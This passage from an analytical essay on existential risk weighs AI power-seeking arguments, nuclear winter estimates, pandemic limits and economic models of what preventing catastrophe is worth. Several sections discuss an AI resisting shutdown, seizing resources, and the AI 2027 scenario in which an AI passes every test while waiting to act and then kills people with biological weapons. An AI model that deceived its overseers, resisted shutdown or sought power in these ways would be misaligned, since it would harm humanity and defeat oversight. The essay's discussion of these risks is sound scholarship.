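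Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V\*(s, γ) is the most the agent could collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The definition measures how well an agent could expect to do from a given position if nobody yet knew its goals.

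Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under "most" reward functions. They defined "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how often the claim holds. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being shut down, and no two rewards are equal. A random shuffle puts the highest reward on shutdown one time in ten, so the agent does better by staying on in the other nine cases.

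Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", an inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and nine states lie outside it, the same method implies that the agent will choose to count sheep forever in 91% of shuffles. If that is right, the danger is easy to remedy. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see all 91 states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown.

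He also objects that shuffling rewards tells us little about how an agent acquires its values. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but that does not make a decent person likely to rob her. And Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that an agent that avoids shutdown would also seize resources at everyone else's expense.

Thorstad's criticism is strongest against people who think catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so their argument requires that training normally produces dangerous goals. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can assume much less, because a single system with the wrong goals might be enough to cause a catastrophe, although it would have to overcome both people and the other AI systems working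 for them. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not prove that catastrophic power-seeking will occur, but does not show that its probability is negligible.

### Whether people would hand over control

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that the usual story of AI catastrophe undermines itself, because it requires engineers brilliant enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Pinker also regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, according to Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). Alexander expects people to hand control over to AI.

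Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which people do this. The AI behaves well until the problem of controlling it looks solved. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and raises the stock market sharply. In mid-2030, because humans are in its way, it infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the passage with open disbelief and remarks that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was then six weeks away. But that year was the estimate for when superhuman AI would arrive, and the killing comes three years later.

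In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more fully that people would keep control of AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. A new method has to become a product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If an AI took an order for paperclips too literally, they argue, people would notice long before it ran anything important.

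Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience rather than trying to stop one predicted disaster. They argue that nobody knows which harms will arrive, so governments should strengthen defences that help against many of them, such as computer security and public health. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies not to fail.

Gradual trust protects well against a system that makes obvious mistakes, but poorly against the kind of AI in *AI 2027*, which does well on every test because it is waiting to act. Slow adoption by hospitals may not help much either if trouble starts inside an AI company, where staff use the newest systems first. An AI also might not wait to be given access, as the recent break-ins to a simulated company network suggest. Still, better computer security and public health would be useful whoever is right,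 so people who fear extinction can support much of this programme.

### Long chains of reasoning

In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval, Pinker accuses people who worry about AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another until they are far beyond anything plausible. Each link, he says, "exponentiates our ignorance". This does not depend on how capable AI becomes. If a disaster needs ten things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is only

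0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The arithmetic works the other way when there are several routes to the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misaligned systems, deliberate misuse, failures within organisations and reckless competition. Five independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total of

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

The belief that all will be well can also depend on many hypothetical steps. Engineers must notice the problem, their company must stop, and its competitors must stop too. Pinker is right that people should be less sure of conclusions that depend on many such steps, but they can be less sure without thinking the disaster improbable.

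His warning is more persuasive against people who treat one alarming result as proof of the whole scenario. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from an initial failure to extinction needs separate evidence. A model's ability to break into a computer network shows that one step is possible, but not that the damage would spread, that people would fail to stop it, or that nobody would survive.

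Pinker dismisses numerical estimates of AI extinction as "moods with decimal points", in a phrase that Robbins quotes. The science writer Philip Ball objects to the framing more than to the figures. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists have assumed that the people who make the technology must know best whether it will kill everyone, and have asked little about where their claims come from. That is a fair complaint, since skill at training a model does not make someone an expert on the collapse of societies. But it is a reason to trust an estimate less, and gives no reason to replace 10% with a number close to zero. (Ball also thinks the industry has imposed this story on the public. Alexander replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.)

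Sceptics can also point out that every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong. Orsi's good answer is that people who dismiss such predictions will be wrong only once, and nobody will be left to correct them. The record is more informative about lesser catastrophes, because some people would survive to count them.

### How bad a nuclear winter would be

Few people doubt that a large nuclear war would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly. The dispute is about the famine afterwards, and in particular about how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how far harvests would fall.

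Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known recent estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. In their worst case, Russia and the United States explode about 4,400 weapons, and burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, and within three or four years crops yield about 90% fewer calories. The weapons kill 360 million people, and more than five billion starve. A war between India and Pakistan that sent up 5 million tonnes of soot would cut global crop calories by about 7%, and with larger weapons and more targets such a war could starve more than two billion people.

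In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 small nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan. Their result was much milder because most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Soot rises highest in a firestorm, where many fires merge and draw in air from all sides. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not, and a modern concrete city might burn less readily than Hiroshima's wooden houses. Robock and colleagues replied that Reisner's group had modelled a thinly built suburb with too little to burn.

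Real fires have given some support to both sides. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Carl Sagan warned that the smoke could damage harvests across South Asia. The smoke stayed low and had little effect beyond the region. But large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 pushed smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. The amounts were far smaller than those in the nuclear scenarios, and nobody can test the effects of a burning city by experiment.

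The link between cold weather and starvation is also uncertain. Xia and colleagues did not account for farmers switching crops, which might reduce deaths, or for the loss of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them. They also assumed that countries would stop trading food. Far fewer people would starve if trade continued and people ate the grain now fed to animals.

Even the worst case of nuclear winter would leave a billion or more people alive. Australia and New Zealand are far from the likely targets, the surrounding oceans would moderate the cold, and both countries normally grow far more food than their people eat. Most of the soot would fall out within about a decade. So most analysts, including many who take nuclear winter seriously, expect some people to survive.

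Whether a nuclear war would reach the threshold for a catastrophe may well depend on the soot. The threshold, a tenth of humanity, is now about 820 million people, more than twice the number the weapons themselves would kill in the worst case. If Reisner's group is right and their result holds for larger wars, a full-scale exchange could be the deadliest event in history and still fall short of the threshold, unless the collapse of trade and medicine killed hundreds of millions more.

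### Obstacles to a pathogen that kills everyone

A pandemic can cause extinction only by reaching almost everyone and killing almost everyone it reaches. Even the most lethal diseases tend to leave survivors. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. It killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected at first, but milder strains soon spread, rabbits evolved resistance, and the population partly recovered. People can also close borders, avoid each other and develop vaccines. Even in the scenario *AI 2027*, where a superintelligence releases a dozen biological weapons, it needs drones to kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

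Disease has wiped out species, however. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians has probably driven about 90 species extinct since the 1970s. It infects hundreds of species, so it can persist in one while it kills off another. Most of these 90 species lived in small areas, unlike humans, but the example shows that a pathogen does not always become milder before it wipes out its host.

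It would be hard in practice for an attacker to get round these limits by releasing several engineered pathogens at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies such programmes, attributes many of their failures to a lack of the practical skill that scientists learn by working together and cannot get from a manual. Motive is another obstacle, because governments want weapons their own people will survive, and very few groups want everybody dead. Thorstad has argued on similar grounds that Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century rests on little evidence.

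AI makes a lack of skill less of an obstacle to a biological attack. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested language models on problems that arise in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got 44% of the questions right, compared with 22% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities, and newer models are far more capable. Advice does not replace practical skill, and an attacker would still need equipment and materials. But more people could now attempt what once took a team of specialists, and a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity without being able to kill everyone.

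AI help does less to remove the other barriers to extinction, because people would still live in scattered places, vary in their immunity and take steps to protect themselves. The argument that a pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction therefore remains fairly strong, but the argument that one is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is weaker than it was when only large laboratories had the necessary skills.

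### Whether alarm does more harm than good

Pinker also thinks predictions of doom may be counterproductive. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that fear of an imagined catastrophe can help cause a real one. An imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union spurred the American nuclear build-up of the 1960s, and the possibility that Saddam Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. People also have limited attention and may give up on the future if they think it is already lost.

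The clearest example of warnings causing harm is al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. The group's programme came to little, but in a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that it had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Alarm has sometimes helped, even when it rested on uncertain science. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act on disarmament. Scientists' warnings about the ozone layer led to an international treaty in 1987, well before most of the predicted harm had occurred. A few cases cannot show whether alarm usually helps, which probably depends on who hears the warning and what they can do about it.

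Whether to publicise a risk is a separate question from how large it is. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of human extinction from AI could still think that frightening the public will speed up an arms race, while someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could want far more publicity because almost nobody is working on the problem. It is also possible to prioritise a danger without publicising it, as the funders of the 2022 forecasting tournament recognised in their caution about engineered pathogens.

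## What reducing the risk is worth to people now alive

The argument's second premise is that the loss would be immense. Its size depends on whose lives count, and hardly anyone objects to counting people already alive. For decades, governments have put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, so their methods can show whether the interests of living people alone justify more spending on prevention.

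### What a government will pay to prevent a death

Economists usually start from choices people already make about danger. Suppose 10,000 workers each need an extra $1,420 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $14.2 million for bearing it. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. American agencies mostly rely on wage comparisons like this one, while European agencies tend to survey people about what they would pay for more safety.

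The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The round figure of $10 million that many economists still use is therefore somewhat low.

The imaginary programme costs $100 million and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which saves 8,200 expected lives at about $12,000 each. A national government might count only its own people. The United States has about 340 million, so the programme saves 340 expected American lives at $294,000 each. The Department of Transportation would pay 48 times as much to save a life, so the programme is easily worth its cost even counting only American lives.

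A private donor has better alternatives. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the charity evaluator's list of programmes it considers exceptionally cost-effective, puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets), on grants from 2022 to 2024. To match them, the imaginary programme would have to achieve its one-in-a-million cut for between $29 million and $45 million. The evidence for the charities is also far stronger. Many good studies have measured the effects of malaria nets, whereas the one-in-a-million cut is an assumption. The charities also mostly save children under five, who have nearly all their lives ahead of them.

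The verdict therefore depends on who is spending. A government that would otherwise put the money into safer roads should fund the programme. A donor who would otherwise buy malaria nets should not, unless the programme is two or three times as effective as assumed or the donor also cares about future generations. (A government that valued foreign lives as highly as its citizens' would buy malaria nets too, so passing its test does not make the programme the best use of public money.)

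### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a whole society should spend on making AI safer if it cares only about its present members. He starts from Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high as that death rate. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid, so he builds a model to work out the right amount for AI.

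In the model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life, which β discounts because it comes later. More spending means less consumption now but a better chance of having a later life at all. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good either way:

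u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is how far that dollar lowers the chance of extinction, times the value of surviving. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

The term η measures how well spending works, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests cautious values for each factor. Spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. So

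0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That level falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

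Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than it costs. In Jones's model, this happens roughly when

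ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all the removable risk. At baseline values, ξ × T × WTP = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, WTP falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

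These results look too high given the model's assumptions. Someone who gives up 15.8% of income for ten years loses about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses. In return, their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be that the model measures spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year's. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. On the baseline assumptions, the right amount to spend would then be 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and nothing for a 1% risk. It would also be nothing in far more than a third of the random runs.

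The corrected model still implies enormous spending for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the danger within a decade, but no spending for a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38%.

That second answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Jones's curve is steepest at the start, but even there, with an American GDP of about $30 trillion, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk costs about $8.7 billion. The imaginary programme achieves the same cut for $100 million, and would be worth funding as long as there was enough risk left to cut. By contrast, Jones's back-of-envelope formula never gives zero spending if η stays the same, because a tenth of the risk justifies about a tenth of the spending.

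People usually take the easiest and most useful measures first, so a society that has spent little may still have some cheap ones left, such as basic tests of dangerous abilities. A result of zero is therefore a good reason to reject a vast programme against a small risk, but not a cheap one. The $8.7 billion also buys protection for everyone on Earth. It comes to $25 million per American life, but only about $1 million per life if all 8.2 billion people are counted.

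Jones publicly recommends spending much less than his model implies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides for an October 2025 talk, Jones (2025) calls $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which is worth spending if it saves 100,000 Americans, valuing each life at $10 million. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%, would be enough. This is much easier to defend than the model's 15.8%, provided there is something useful to spend the money on.

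### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a broader case in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, covering nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the three dangers gives a 17% chance of such an event in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade if the risk is constant. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

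Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the American government, including prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, and a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens. The government would also take nuclear missiles off high alert, promise to keep AI out of the systems that control them, and fund research into making AI systems do what people intend.

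They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points, so with a population of 330 million,

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 expected American lives

At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used at the time, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Governments discount benefits that come later. If all the costs fall now, all the benefits come in ten years, and the discount rate is a high 7% a year, the package is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive now. With what they regard as more realistic figures, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

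The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that might, for all anyone knows, be ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That may well be true, but it rests on intuition. Someone who puts the risk over the decade at 0.2% instead of 1.85% would have to believe that the package halves it to get the same reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the package is not worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

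The argument is stronger if the biological measures are considered separately. They account for most of the cost, and ordinary pandemics may be enough to justify them. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad has happened about once a century, so cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than these measures would cost. This reasoning doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. The rest of the spending is up to $10 billion each for nuclear weapons and AI. Those measures would be worth $20 billion if they lowered the risk by only about 0.003 percentage points.

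Shulman and Thornley also set a limit on what governments should spend. If governments gave full weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, they might have to pay scientists to abandon risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Paying for this could mean cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would not accept that, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not ask them to. Their reasons are respect for fellow citizens and the concern that people who fear such demands would refuse to cooperate on the cheaper measures.

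They would let governments spend more than citizens' own safety justifies, but only as much as citizens want to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for survivors. Longtermists can try to persuade people to give more, but should not lobby for policies that cost more than people are willing to pay.

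They argue that this restraint would reduce safety only slightly, because the best measures come first and later ones partly duplicate them. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of infection on that scale lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a detection network has already halved the chance that such an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same laboratories lower the total risk by only 0.25 points.

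### Whether governments can price such uncertain risks

American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but they have rarely done so for catastrophes. According to *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), no agency had tried, in a public assessment of a regulation, to value pandemic mitigation, the control of misaligned AI or the prevention of bioterrorism. The Supreme Court had also let agencies treat some small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

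One alternative is the precautionary principle, under which governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins rejects it, partly because it often gives no clear guidance. For example, it could rule out both building an AI that might kill people and giving up an AI that might stop a pandemic. Phillips-Robins instead proposes amending Circular A-4, the main federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so that agencies quantify catastrophic risks but also defend their decisions in words. Multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss gives a result too fragile to settle the matter alone.

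Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has since stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths it avoids by limiting fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that it would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing risks to life, called using a value of zero unprecedented.

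The evidence that air pollution kills people is far better than the evidence behind any estimate of AI risk. If uncertainty is reason enough to leave those deaths out of a cost-benefit analysis, no measure against an unprecedented catastrophe could pass one. Shulman and Thornley's strategy of asking governments to extend a method they already use is therefore less secure than it was, although the reasoning behind the method has not changed.

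### What other economists object to

Spending on asteroid defence shows that society will pay to avoid one kind of extinction, but much less than $10 million a life. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of an impact wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 expected American lives, at roughly $750,000 each. Yet asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults said NASA should not do it.

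Chevalier suggests that people may really think extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may be unable to judge whether spending on a remote danger is adequate. The second explanation seems more likely, since it is hard to see why someone should mind dying less if everyone else died too. Even if $750,000 is the right price, the imaginary programme would still be worth funding at $294,000 per American life, but Shulman and Thornley's whole package, at about $2.2 million per life on their cautious assumptions, would not.

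Chevalier also warns that countries may leave the cost to others. An American who stays home during a pandemic is safer than one who does not, but a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone equally, including countries that pay nothing. Worse, if the United States held back its AI companies, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might take greater risks. Sharing the cost would help a good deal, because a measure too expensive for one country can be worth funding for twenty together, but they would need a way to make each other pay.

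In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari asks what the money would buy. With Covid, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. Many proposed AI safety measures would also slow development, so any delay in AI's benefits counts against them. Lashkari points out that the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the harms more concrete. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) adds that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse. If some of them are right, part of a larger budget would do harm.

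The economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that people will not do this because AI is worth too much to them. He sees this as a reason for optimism. In the scenario he considers, an AI kills people because it fears they will destroy it. But he argues that people have no reason to destroy something so valuable, so the AI has no reason to be afraid. Gans is more worried about malicious people using AI, which he expects to become a danger sooner.

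His argument answers only the fear of an AI that kills in self-defence. The machine in Bostrom's example turns the solar system into a calculator because it needs the material, not to protect itself, and it would need the material just as much if people found the machine useful. People can also value AI in general while replacing a particular system with a better one. Gans's doubts about a slowdown are harder to dismiss, because they apply even if the danger is real. If only a slowdown works and nobody will slow down, a larger safety budget achieves nothing, whatever a life is worth.

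### When AI's benefits justify some risk

Living people also stand to gain from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. In this example, society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10 ÷ 1 = 10. The value in the United States today is about 6, so by this rule the country should use the AI despite the risk.

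How long that takes depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, people must become 55 times richer before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is about one in three. If satisfaction levels off faster, as many economists assume, people need to become only 57% richer, so society should stop using the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI carries a 2% annual risk instead of 1%, society should not use it at all under either assumption.

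Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. If satisfaction levels off at the faster rate, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth alone, and up to 29% if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate. More wealth adds little to a rich person's life, but a cure for cancer directly offsets the risk of extinction because both change the same person's chance of dying.

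Jones describes his annual risk figures as "completely made up" and presents the models as a way to see which assumptions matter. The models leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. If a few years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the fact that 20% is tolerable is no reason to accept it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes progress on safety in his models and still finds that people now alive should often accept a high probability of catastrophe. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. In the online discussion of the paper, he says that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. One critic there expects people to cite the result in favour of speeding up AI anyway, although it leaves out nearly all the moral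 and practical problems.

These benefits strengthen the case for safety measures that cause no delay, because surviving is worth more if AI would make later life longer and richer. But they count against slowing AI down. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to around 30 million more deaths. To save as many lives, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if we count years of life rather than lives, since most of those 30 million would be old. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could easily believe that an extra year of safety work would lower the risk by 0.37 points. A superforecaster who puts the whole risk at 0.38% could not, because the extra year would have to eliminate nearly all of it.

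## What reducing the risk is worth if future generations count

If only people now living count, the imaginary programme that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million costs about $12,000 per expected life saved. If future people count equally, the cost could be $2,000 or one cent, depending mostly on how long humanity would last after surviving the present danger.

### Bostrom's calculation

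In 2013 Bostrom assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, there is room for

10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁶ future lives

He then lowered the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

A reduction in risk far too small for anyone to detect is therefore worth 100 million lives in expectation. The imaginary programme reduces the risk by 100 times as much, so it would save ten billion expected lives at a cost of one cent each. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ future lives a conservative estimate. If people settle other star systems and conscious minds can run on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives.

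The calculation assumes that creating a happy person is at least as valuable as saving one, that future lives are worth living on average, and that their value adds up without limit. It also assumes that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend this last assumption in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that when something happens makes no difference to how much it matters.

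A slight preference for the present would change the result completely. A billion people who live for a century each means ten million births a year. If each year of delay makes a life count 1% less, all the births of the next billion years count for about a billion lives today, and Bostrom's tiny cut in risk is worth ten lives. Most moral philosophers reject such a preference, since it is hard to see why a person's suffering should matter less because they were born later. Economists are more divided. In one survey of those who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed that this rate should be zero.

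Bostrom multiplies the reduction in risk by the number of lives the Earth could support over a billion years. His main empirical assumption, which is easy to miss, is that humanity would last that long once it got past the present danger.

### A more cautious version

Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that our actions today matter most for their effect on the far future. Most actions have no predictable effect thousands of years later. Actions that change the risk of extinction are an exception because extinction is permanent, as humans would almost certainly not evolve a second time. The argument therefore works best for a short list of dangers. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only this minimal longtermism, and leave open whether there are many other good ways to improve the far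 future.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴. Because this number depends on small chances of settling space or creating digital minds, they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. For the lowest estimate, they leave out both possibilities and assume that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives in each century. The table gives the expected number of lives that $100 would save.

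| $100 spent on | If 10¹⁴ future people | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

They compare these with malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection saves far fewer lives than nets for the same money, pandemic preparation saves slightly fewer, and only AI safety saves more. The cautious version of the argument therefore depends on AI, the danger whose figures have the least evidence behind them.

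Greaves and MacAskill base their AI figure on two assumptions, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The 0.1% is modest, since even the superforecasters of 2022 gave 0.38% for extinction from AI. The 1% is a guess, but it could be far too high without changing the conclusion. Spent on bed nets, the same $1 billion would save 250,000 lives. With 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety work would match that by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply a reduction 4,000 times as large.

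But 10¹⁴ future people is still a high estimate for anyone who thinks humanity is in serious danger. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive only four more centuries on average.

### Thorstad's challenge

David Thorstad turns this observation into an argument in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value and the equal importance of future people, so that his conclusion will carry weight with those who already believe in the cause. Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

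v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life, if the risk is 20%, and 999v if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose an effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later risks. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The effort is therefore worth

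fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but a world that faces such a risk every century has only five centuries' worth of expected value to save, counting this one. Halving a 2% risk adds one point and protects fifty centuries' worth. Eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth only v, the value of one century.

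A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% in every century, but 0.5v if it is 0.2%. In a shorter version of the paper for a general audience, Thorstad says that people who warn of terrible danger to win support for prevention may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents".

On Thorstad's model, Bostrom's 100 million lives fall to 500 if the risk is 20% and each century holds ten billion lives. The imaginary programme would save 50,000 expected lives at $2,000 each. That is still slightly better than the $3,500 to $5,500 per life of GiveWell's best charities, though the evidence is far weaker. Prevention can therefore still be worth funding, but it loses the enormous advantage that was supposed to make weak evidence tolerable.

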